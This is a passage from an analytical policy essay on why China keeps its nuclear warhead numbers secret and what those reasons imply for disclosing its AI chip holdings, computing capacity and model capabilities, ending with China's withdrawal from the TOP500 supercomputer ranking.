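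*Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) traces China's approach to arms control to experiences like the test ban. China's grievance over the test ban is about limits rather than disclosure, but a published warhead count makes a convenient starting point for a limit. In *What's in it for China?* (Perkovich, 2019), a nuclear expert in Beijing explains that Chinese leaders worry that if they agree on one issue, the United States will keep demanding more. The expert, who personally thought China should join the talks, asked what Washington would offer in return, and Perkovich had no answer.

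Fear of freezing a gap seems to make China bargain harder, but it didn't stop China from signing the test ban.

A related worry may explain some of China's silence about its future plans. In the introduction to Li and Zhao, the physicist Li Bin writes that Chinese security experts pay particular attention to "technical lagging", the danger that another country masters a military technology before China does. China therefore develops some weapons mainly to learn how they work. It mastered the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mostly by radiation, in the 1980s and never deployed it. Foreigners who asked what the bomb was for got no clear answer because, according to Wu, China hadn't yet decided whether to deploy it. Such indecision wouldn't explain why China keeps its current warhead count secret, since the government presumably knows that number.

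### Political trust and struggle

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks political considerations now matter more than military calculations in China's nuclear policy. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) argues that President Xi Jinping sees a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States accept China's political system and coexist with it peacefully. Chinese leaders use "strategic stability" to mean a stable relationship in this broad sense, whereas American experts use it to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first or start an arms race. Beijing therefore wants to repair political relations before it discusses nuclear weapons, while Washington wants to discuss the weapons because relations are bad.

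Zhao also says that decision-making has become more secretive and that Xi has sidelined China's traditional nuclear experts. Many of them did not expect the recent expansion and still don't understand its military purpose. After foreign researchers found the new missile silos in 2021, the Chinese government said nothing, and state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later denied that China was expanding its forces significantly. Zhao finds this odd, because if China was building silos mainly in response to better American weapons, it had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

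According to McGuire, Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle, and the same idea appears in Chinese writing on transparency. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, two of the scholars Wu surveys in the Li and Zhao volume, describe an American "dilemma of transparency", in which the United States asks a rival for information, expects it to refuse, and then uses the refusal to discredit it. Officials who believe this will treat a request for warhead numbers as a hostile act, whatever the numbers are.

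The best evidence that trust matters comes from the 1980s and 1990s, when China was far weaker than it is now. According to Wu, American visitors in those decades saw almost all of the facilities where China researched and developed nuclear weapons, along with its test sites. The hosts knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The exchanges stopped after the Cox Report, a US congressional report from 1999, accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which Beijing denied.

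These visits show that weakness does not always lead to secrecy, and they are good evidence that trust affects how much China reveals. But an attacker could not have learned where the missiles were from a tour of laboratories and test sites. A weak country could sensibly show its laboratories to a friendly power and still hide its launchers, so the visits do not show that trust would be enough for China to disclose how many weapons it has deployed.

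Zhao's explanation also fits recent changes better than it fits the long record, because Xi's centralisation of power can't explain a practice much older than his presidency. China refused to give a total under leaders with very different politics and in both good and bad periods of relations with Washington.

### Secrecy as a habit

China may keep its warhead numbers secret partly out of habit. Wu writes in the Li and Zhao volume that after 1949 the new government faced such serious threats that it classified everything to do with the military. He thinks this was reasonable then, but that many of the rules survived through inertia. In 2016 the government still kept the address of its missile force's headquarters off every map, although it had received several senior American officials there.

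China also lacks good procedures for declassifying information, so information may stay secret forever. A regulation on open government took effect in 2008 and requires government bodies to report each year on the information they release. The foreign ministry received 119 requests from the public in 2013. When Wu wrote, the defence ministry had never published such a report.

China's military secrecy can have strange results. Russians could tour the Chinese destroyer *Guangzhou* in 2007, three years before the Chinese public could. Officials who hide things from their own citizens but show them to foreigners aren't carefully working out what would help an enemy. In 2014, an environmental monitoring office in Shaanxi province confirmed the existence of the DF-41 missile, apparently by accident, in a routine inspection report, and the office's website then became unavailable.

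Yet officials can break the habit when leaders tell them to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* describes a series of international commitments that required China to give "highly protected information" to international authorities. China's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections shows the same willingness. Habit probably explains China's silence on questions that no senior official has considered, but it is a less convincing explanation when foreign governments have asked for the same number for decades and senior officials have repeatedly considered the request.

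### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a more general account of why governments refuse inspections, based on the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector must see enough to be sure that a country is keeping an agreement, but may also see things that would help in a war against that country, such as where its weapons are or how few of them work.

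In their model, one state could secretly build weapons while another watches it. In each period, the watching state detects this with probability τ. Greater openness raises τ, but it also improves the watching state's prospects if it attacks or builds up its own forces. An agreement has to meet two conditions.

Under the first, cheating must not pay. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

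[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, S is the value of the agreement that a cheater would lose, G is the gain from succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the agreement ends, either because the new weapons work and everyone learns of them or because the attempt fails and the watching state detects it. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, τ must be at least 0.44. If G rises to 100, τ must be at least 0.89, because others have to watch a country more closely when it could gain more by cheating.

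The second condition sets a maximum level of openness, above which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the agreement. Suppose this maximum is τ = 0.6. In the first example, an agreement is possible at any level between 0.44 and 0.6. In the second, no agreement is possible, because the level that reassures one side is unsafe for the other. If inspections could reveal only whether a state was cheating, there would be no maximum, and the two sides could always find an agreement that suited both.

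Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that this problem is acute for weak countries and isn't specific to China. In the early 1930s Britain, a democracy with the world's largest empire, opposed international inspections of armaments partly because its own stocks had fallen dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This reasoning is very close to Teng's argument.

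Strong countries also worry about what inspections would reveal. The CIA warned in 1951 that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", and later decided that it could not accept its own proposal. So a government's refusal to be inspected doesn't prove that it is the weaker side.

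The trade-off may explain why China refuses to disclose even a total, which would do it little harm. A total that nobody could check would do little to reassure Washington. To check it, inspectors would need to visit the places where China keeps its warheads, and knowing those locations would make an attacker less uncertain about whether a first strike would succeed. A Chinese official might well refuse to give a total in order to avoid a later request for inspections. The model covers agreements to limit weapons, from which both sides gain by spending less. China would make no such gain by only disclosing a number, so even a small risk could be reason enough to refuse.

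### Whether the secrecy has outlasted the weakness

China now has many more missiles than in the 1970s, so doubt about hidden missiles adds less to an attacker's risk of retaliation. Wu counts 320 silos in the three new fields. Suppose that each holds a missile, that an attacker knows where they all are, and that it again has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 96 percent. If the attacker also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has hidden other missiles, this rises to 98 percent. The increase is two percentage points, compared with 41 in the example with 20 missiles.

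China still has reasons to worry. On average, only about three of the 320 missiles would survive, and American missile defences might stop three. The silos may not all be full, and an exact warhead total would help an attacker estimate how many are empty. The calculation also assumes that each missile survives or fails independently, whereas an attack on China's command system could disable many at once. Wu reports that China's nuclear establishment still doubts whether its weapons would survive in future. Jiang adds that satellites and cyber operations using AI may make hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, which would be worst for countries with small arsenals.

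But the weakness explanation becomes impossible to refute if any American improvement can leave China too weak to be open, because then no amount of Chinese growth would count against it. Whether China gives a rounded total is a fairer test, because Wu thought in 2016 that it could safely do so. In the same year, in the Li and Zhao volume, Wu reported Li Bin's view that China's weapons were becoming better able to survive an attack and would come to depend on "geographical ambiguity instead of quantitative ambiguity". China would still hide where its weapons were but would have less need to hide how many it had. Ten years later, the arsenal is about twice as large and China still won't give a number.

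The silo fields also fit poorly with the weakness explanation for another reason. In 2013 Wu wrote that nobody could find China's silos on Google Earth, although he allowed that American spy satellites might. China then built 320 silos in the open desert, where researchers could find them in commercial satellite images. A country that still relied mainly on concealment would be unlikely to do this. The new silos protect China by their number, because an attacker would have to use at least one warhead on each, including the empty ones. The government could have announced the silos as a warning, following the textbook advice to display strength, or explained them as a response to American weapons. Instead it said nothing and then denied a significant expansion, so it got little of the benefit of either approach. Habit and closed politics explain this response better than fear of attack does.

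The Soviet Union is a rough comparison. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air, an idea known as Open Skies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as spying. The United States then had roughly ten times as many nuclear warheads, so the refusal fits the weakness explanation. In 1987, when the Soviet stockpile was larger than the American one, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

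The Soviet Union had roughly caught up by the 1970s, but it still refused inspections in the negotiations of 1980 to 1983. Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why its position had changed by 1987. First, American negotiators asked for less. They wanted regular access to only one production facility, and they devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Second, Soviet political leaders reexamined the military's objections and decided that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

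The Soviet Union thus became more open only after it had become strong. Even then, it stayed secretive for years after the original reason for secrecy had faded, until new leaders overruled the people who benefited from it. This fits the argument of Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that domestic political changes can make arms control between adversaries possible. One such change is a new leader, which China has not had since 2012.

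The first premise therefore explains why the secrecy began and why China still hides the locations of its weapons, which it has good reason to do. It is much less convincing as an explanation of why China refuses to give even a rounded total today. Distrust of Washington and habit probably account for a good part of that refusal, and neither would disappear just because China caught up.

### What each reason would mean for AI

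| Reason for secrecy | What China would guard most in AI | What would make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of attack | Locations of data centres and sources of chips, more than rough totals | Confidence that nobody could use the information to do harm |
| Openness favours the strong | Whatever it is behind in, while it advertises what it does well | Catching up |
| Fear of freezing a lead | Any figure that could become the basis for a limit | Terms that leave it free to grow |
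| Political distrust | Whatever Washington asks for | Better relations |
| Habit | What the state and the army hold, more than what companies hold | An order from the top |

Of China's reasons for nuclear secrecy, fear of attack applies least to AI. A nuclear force can deter an enemy if a single missile survives, so even a little doubt about hidden missiles is very valuable. A country that loses half of its chips, by contrast, loses about half of its computing power, and the possibility that it has hidden a few more doesn't protect the others. China could still lose a great deal if Washington learned where its chips came from, but the harm would grow gradually as Washington found out more.

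The transparency–security trade-off applies more directly, though it is hard to say whether it would be better or worse for AI than for missiles. Civilian and military users can run the same chips, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a military capability looks like a civilian one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study this problem for technology in general and note that governments don't want to give up valuable civilian uses to control military ones. On the other hand, Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites that civilian firms run, because these hold fewer military secrets, so a commercial data centre is much less sensitive to inspect than a missile base.

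China's response to particular offers could also suggest which of the five reasons is likeliest. If China agreed to exchange rough chip totals but refused to say where the chips were, the likeliest reason would be fear of attack. If it suspended an exchange over arms sales to Taiwan, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024, political distrust would be the likelier reason. If it refused to share evaluation results even in a field where Chinese models did as well as American ones, distrust or habit would be a much likelier reason than weakness.

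## Whether China is the weaker side in AI and what exposure would cost it

The argument's second premise is that China is the weaker side in AI. This is clearly true for chips but only partly true for models, where the gap is harder to measure.

### The gap in computing power

McGuire's estimate that China will make about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026 is near the middle of the published range. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a think tank, the Institute for Progress, that puts Huawei's share at 1 to 2 percent. Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the high end of its range. McGuire's earlier estimate, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, was 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027.

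These estimates differ partly because McGuire's 2 percent compares China with all US firms, while Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. Epoch's comparison leaves out Google and other American companies that design AI chips, which makes the Chinese share look larger. It also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, which has the opposite effect, though probably a smaller one.

The choice of unit matters even more. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. But Huawei's best chip has roughly half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, a ratio of one to 26. Chip counts can make China look much stronger than it is. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that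 Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, which looks close to Nvidia's 2.2 million.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a far more optimistic estimate, calculating that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if they made nothing else. But AI processors also need very fast memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory. It also estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled.

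China's share of the world's installed computing power is larger than its share of production because it has imported so many chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China made itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's separate data on chip owners and gets about 11 percent for China, measured by the electricity the chips draw. This measure overstates the share of a country with less efficient chips. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites an older Epoch estimate of 15 percent. The United States therefore has roughly five to seven times as much computing power as China. The gap is wider between the two countries' largest single sites. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia,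 has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

All these figures for China are uncertain. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their own numbers for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China publishes so little. Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly a million H100s.

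Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing power it rents. So China's share of the world's chips may be a poor guide to the computing power its developers can use.

China does publish one figure for its total computing power. According to Tao, organisers of a Chinese computing conference announced that the country had reached 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations per second) at 16-bit precision by June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100 chips. Epoch's smuggling figures imply the equivalent of around two million by the end of that year. The later date explains some of the difference. The Chinese total may also leave out smuggled chips, but outsiders can't tell whether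 it does.

### The gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rates China as level with the United States and its allies in models, behind them in chips and cloud computing, and ahead in raw materials, energy and devices.

Estimates of the gap vary with the test and the date. McGuire's eight-month figure dates from before the Beijing summit in spring 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* compared general benchmark scores on December 3 and found the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available American models. For hacking, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, so the hacking figure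 may be the better guide to what security officials care about.

The gap between American and Chinese AI may be about to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also gives nine months, up from a range of three to six months. He attributes the increase to Washington and the American AI companies, which moved in November to block chip smuggling, the rental of computing power abroad and the copying of American models all at once.

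All of these comparisons use released models. The November Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If an unreleased American model were six months ahead of the public ones, a measured gap of three months would actually be nine. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but outsiders can't tell how good those models are.

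A country with a seventh of the computing power could be only months behind for two reasons. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model even if the country has too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. Copying American models also helps.

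Computing power is also spread over many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world's total in a single national project, which would have at least as much as OpenAI. By Epoch's newer figure, that would take every AI chip in China. But even half of those chips would be enough for a very large project, so China's total is a poor guide to how good its best model could be.

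### Beijing's controls on its own technology

China also has AI technology that it wants to keep from foreigners. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that developers have already published, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

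A government has little reason to restrict exports of technology that everyone else already has, so the draft suggests that Beijing thinks it leads in some areas. But Beijing could also use the list to bargain. In November 2025 Washington suspended an expansion of its own export rules for a year, and in return China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Beijing may have learned from this that a control it can offer to lift is useful in negotiations. The ministry gave preventing misuse as another aim.

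The second premise, that China is the weaker side in AI, is therefore clearly true for chips. It is only loosely true for released models, and it may be truer for unreleased ones, though the evidence there is poor. It is false for energy and raw materials.

### What Washington would learn

The third premise requires disclosure to give Washington information that it lacks and could use against China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes this easy to believe. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

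Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s, whereas developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them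 on.

Earlier guidance had left this route open. In May, the bureau said that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese-owned company, wherever it is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), but a Chinese company could still rent chips that a Malaysian company owned.

The new rule depends on what the seller knows. If China declared that its companies were renting 5,000 chips at a particular data centre in Malaysia, anyone who later sold chips to that data centre would find it hard to claim they didn't know Chinese companies were using it. The declaration could therefore cut off China's supply through that data centre.

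BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had called for more transparency about AI two months earlier. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Treasury is asking China to disclose its AI resources while also working to take them away.

Disclosure would also give Washington new information about how China uses computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know this unless cloud companies check who their customers are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports no known case of a provider sharing its figures with the government. US intelligence agencies may have better estimates, but they don't publish them.

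Even a single national total would help Washington estimate how much compute is getting past export controls. Epoch's median figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1.3 million were legal imports or Chinese-made. Washington could subtract that 1.3 million from whatever total China declared. A total of 1.5 million would suggest that smuggling was a minor problem, while three million would suggest that smuggled chips made up more than half of China's compute. The result would be rough, because the estimates of legal imports and domestic production have errors too, but it would be much better than the current range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents.

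### What replaces the disarming strike

No single American action against Chinese computing power would be nearly as final as a disarming strike on China's nuclear forces. There are four main candidates for the AI counterpart to such a strike.

| Possible cost of exposure | Plausibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | High | Good on paper, but China can't recover lost time |
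| Action against smuggling and foreign rental | High | Partial, because finding new routes takes time |
| Sabotage of data centres | Low in peacetime | Poor while chips are hard to replace |
| Lost bargaining power | Moderate | Moderate, because the numbers go out of date |

Washington has loosened and tightened its export controls in the past year. In January it began to consider licences case by case for the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip than it had allowed China before, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In November it closed the rental route. A later president could undo either decision in a day, but a Chinese company that had missed a year of training runs would still be a year behind. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 to 24 months.

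Action against smugglers is likely because outsiders can already see some of the routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A detailed declaration would lead investigators to the buyers, and through them to the sellers. It would also be awkward for the Chinese government to certify that its companies had bought chips in breach of US law.

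Sabotage is the nearest equivalent to a disarming strike. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that as companies approach AI that can match people at most tasks, uncertainty about who is ahead could lead a government to consider cyber or physical attacks on data centres. Disclosure could then help a saboteur choose targets, or it could reassure a rival that no attack was necessary. Listing the locations of the biggest sites would reveal little, because they are too large to hide. Epoch could estimate the capacity of the Horinger site without any declaration. Disclosing the locations of smaller or secret sites would add more to their risk of attack.

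McGuire argues that China would accept limits on AI if it believed that the American lead was wide and growing, and that it would have little leverage in such a negotiation. If he is right, proof of a large gap would weaken China's bargaining position. That damage would fade faster than it would after disclosing missiles, which stay in service for decades. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026, so a two-year-old chip count would be of rather little use in judging China's current position.

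The first two harms are much milder than a nuclear strike, but they are also much more likely. The United States has never attacked China's nuclear forces, but it restricted China's access to chips again last month. A Chinese planner can see from such restrictions how Washington might use a list of chips, without having to imagine a war. The third premise is therefore quite strong for where chips come from and where they are located, and weaker for a rough total.

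### When silence gives the number away

Silence protects China only if Washington can't infer from it how strong China is in AI. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can fail to hide anything. They considered sellers who know how good their product is and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers assume that a seller with good news would announce it, so they take silence as bad news, and almost every seller ends up revealing the truth, a process economists call unravelling.

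Suppose a state holds one, two or three million chips, and its rival thinks each number equally likely. The state can prove its number or say nothing, and it always gains by looking stronger. If it stayed silent whatever it held, the rival would guess the average, two million, so a state with three million would do better to prove it. Once the rival realises this, it knows that a silent state has one or two million, and its guess falls to 1.5 million. A state with two million would then do better to prove its number too. Only a state with one million has no reason to do so, and the rival can therefore infer that a silent state has one million.

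The same thing happens in reverse if looking weaker always helps, for instance because a high number would provoke tighter controls. A state with one million then discloses first, followed by a state with two million, and others infer that a state that stays silent has three million. Silence can't conceal a state's number if everyone knows whether it wants to look stronger or weaker.

Silence can protect China when proving either a high or a low chip count would hurt it. Suppose that if China proved it had three million chips, Washington would conclude that its controls leak and crack down, and China would lose 600,000 chips. If China proved it had one million, Washington would conclude that the controls work and refuse to relax them in any future deal, and China would lose 400,000. If it proved it had two million, the evidence would expose some suppliers, and China would lose 100,000. If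 China says nothing in all three cases, officials in Washington continue to disagree about whether the controls work, and policy stays the same. China then loses nothing, and Washington learns nothing from the silence.

This holds only if Washington does nothing while it is unsure. If Washington assumed the worst and cracked down, China would also lose 600,000 chips by staying silent. A state with one or two million chips would then lose less by disclosing its total, and silence would again give the secret away. The November rule suggests that Washington is willing to act without a chip count, so silence may protect China less than Chinese officials hope.

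The original result also needs some assumptions that fit AI chips badly.

- The state can prove its number. China can't easily do this, because no accepted method exists for checking a national total. If it announced one million, Washington might suspect that it was hiding another million. This is probably the most important reason why chip totals don't unravel.
- The state knows its number, and its rival knows that it does. Beijing may not have an accurate count of chips that private companies smuggled in or rented abroad, so its silence could partly be ignorance.
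- Proof costs nothing. Evidence for a total would probably reveal where some of the chips came from.
- Everyone knows whether the state wants to look strong or weak. China seems to want both. Officials complain about the shortage of chips, while conference organisers announce a growing national total. A number that impresses foreign customers may also alarm Washington.

Benchmark scores fit the assumptions much better. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and a high score attracts users, so people suspect that a new model is poor if the company publishes no scores for it. This applies less to scores for dangerous abilities, because a high score may attract regulators instead of customers.

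### What happens when rivals know where they stand

Even if disclosure harmed nobody directly, it could change how recklessly the two countries race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, but care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its level of care is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

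In the paper's model, information tends to make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams each have a skill level anywhere between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance rises to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The chance is also 67 percent if both teams know each other's skill as well as their own.

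Governments already have some idea of their own strength, so exchanging AI data would move them from the second situation to the third. In this example, that makes no difference on average. If the teams are half as hostile, sharing information reduces the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent. If they are fully hostile and skill can range from 0 to 2, sharing raises it from 33 to 42 percent. The model therefore gives no general reason to think that disclosure between rivals is dangerous.

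Disclosure changes which races are dangerous. In a model of an AI race with full hostility and full information, the leader is exactly as careful as it can be without losing its lead. A lead of 0.8 gives a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. Exchanging chip totals would probably show a wide gap and might reassure Washington, whereas exchanging test results for the best models could show a narrow gap and alarm it.

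In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that knowing a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending partly on how much a little extra effort improves a country's chance of winning.

These models leave out the main Chinese worry, which is that Washington would use a list of China's suppliers to cut off its chips. The teams in the models can't take away each other's chips, so the models only help explain accidents in a race. A wide gap might calm American developers but still encourage American officials to widen it.

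### Why the leader keeps secrets too

The United States could disclose its chip total fairly easily, because so much of that information is already public. Epoch estimates that five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and these companies report their spending to shareholders. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four of them plan to spend a combined $650 billion. Washington would therefore learn much more than Beijing from an exchange of totals, which gives Beijing a good reason to ask for something else in return.

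Beijing would most like to know how good the unreleased American models are, and Washington has strong reasons not to say. Chinese researchers would learn what to try from a result showing that some method works. Attackers could use detailed results on hacking to find weak software. American companies also worry that rivals will copy their models. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies should secure their lead by further restricting China's access to chips and disrupting such copying. A company that believes this is unlikely to want Beijing to see its test results.

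The leader may also want to hide how far ahead it is, although Teng argued that strong countries gain by displaying their strength. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where American companies get their best chips made, if it believed those companies were close to AI that matches human abilities. If that is right, a very large lead could be more dangerous to reveal than a moderate one. The same essay says American companies are moving towards closed development, which makes it harder for outsiders, including US allies, to tell how close anyone is to such AI.

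Disclosure would also be difficult for Washington in practice, because private companies own the chips and models and might not want to give a foreign government figures that they keep from each other. Washington could not fully declare even the American chips that China is using if cloud companies don't tell it how much computing power their Chinese customers rent.

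## Disclosing chip holdings and computing capacity

A count of China's advanced chips would be the closest equivalent to a warhead total among the AI disclosures Washington might ask for. China has never released a chip count. But for years it has had to decide whether to publish the speed of its best scientific supercomputers, and it has changed its decision more than once.

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. An operator enters a machine by running Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations, and submitting the result and some hardware details. TOP500's entry for one Chinese machine gives its location, processor, number of cores and power consumption. Nobody has to enter, so a submission is selective voluntary disclosure, the third of the five levels.

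### How China left the ranking

China first topped the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in 2010, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Its Tianhe-2 led from 2013 to 2015, and its Sunway TaihuLight led in 2016 and 2017. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the ranking, recalls that countries treated a place in the top ten as a trophy.

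Then China stopped entering its best machines in the TOP500. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) dates this to 2019, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to around 2021, and Reuters to 2023. Each date has some basis because China withdrew gradually, starting with its fastest machines.

The first known case is from June 2019. Li and Perez, in *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'*, cite unnamed sources who said that Chinese decision makers kept the newest Shuguang supercomputers off that month's Top500 list to avoid worsening the trade dispute. These machines could exceed 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), while the top American machine, Summit, had scored 148.6. On June 21, days after the list came out, the US government added five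 Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, including Sugon, which makes the Shuguang machines, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019).

China had therefore already gone quiet about its supercomputers when Washington blacklisted their builders in 2019, although the usual account puts the blacklisting first. That account doesn't fit 2015 either. Washington blacklisted the university behind Tianhe-2 and three national supercomputing centres that year, but in 2016 China entered TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors, in the Top500 ranking and took first place again.

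*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (2021), an article from the trade publication The Next Platform, relies on an anonymous source who said that two Chinese machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, ran the Linpack benchmark in March 2021. OceanLight sustained 1.05 exaflops, more than twice the speed of the Japanese machine that then led the Top500 list of the fastest supercomputers. In April the US government blacklisted the organisations behind both machines, and China never submitted the results to the list.

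In mid-2022, a Chinese scientist involved in the work said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. China still had 173 machines on the Top500 list, more than any other country. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, doubted there was an order from the top because some Chinese universities were still sending in data, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*.

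The rest of the withdrawal was slow. The number of Chinese machines on the list was still rising in November 2019, when it reached 227, according to CDRinfo. It had fallen to 173 by June 2022, and Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists only 30. A machine drops off the list once 500 others are faster, so a country that enters few new machines loses its places without withdrawing any. The dates suggest that China began holding back its newest top machines in 2019, held back its first exascale machines in 2021, and had almost stopped entering machines by 2023.

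### Why the machines stayed off the list

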